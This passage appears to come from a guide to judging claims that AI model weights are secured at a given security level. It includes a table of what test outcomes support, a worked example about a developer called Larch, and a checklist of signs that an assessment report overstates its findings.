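| "Six attempts, with the skills, time and starting access described here, did not reach the weights." | Penetration test or threat-led test | Attackers with more skill or time |
| "The system withstood a test at this tier (OC4)." | Repeated attempts on every layer, with inside access to make up for a state's extra time, and an intelligence agency's confirmation that the methods were current | OC5 operations, and methods that appear later |

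For Larch, the team could sign the first, second and fourth statements, and the third only with an exception for the chips in the rented room. It couldn't sign the last, because it didn't test every layer repeatedly and no agency checked its methods. The regulator should tell Larch that the assessment neither confirmed nor disproved SL4, and that Larch may publish the signed statements with their conditions but may not shorten them to "independently verified at SL4". If Larch wants the last statement, it can pay for the layer-by-layer test.

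Someone who has only the finished report can look for signs that it claims too much:

- It gives a security level without naming the model, the sites and the copies covered.
- It counts failed attempts but doesn't give the testers' time or starting access.
- It treats "no evidence of a break-in" as evidence that nobody broke in.
- Nearly all its findings concern software, though the claim also depends on chips, buildings and people.
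- It records no dissent. Fifteen people who agree completely about SL4 are either very similar or under pressure.
- It has no expiry date and no list of changes that would cancel the conclusion.
- It presents proof that a test took place as proof that the developer passed. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), a bank can receive its attestation even if the testers reached every target.
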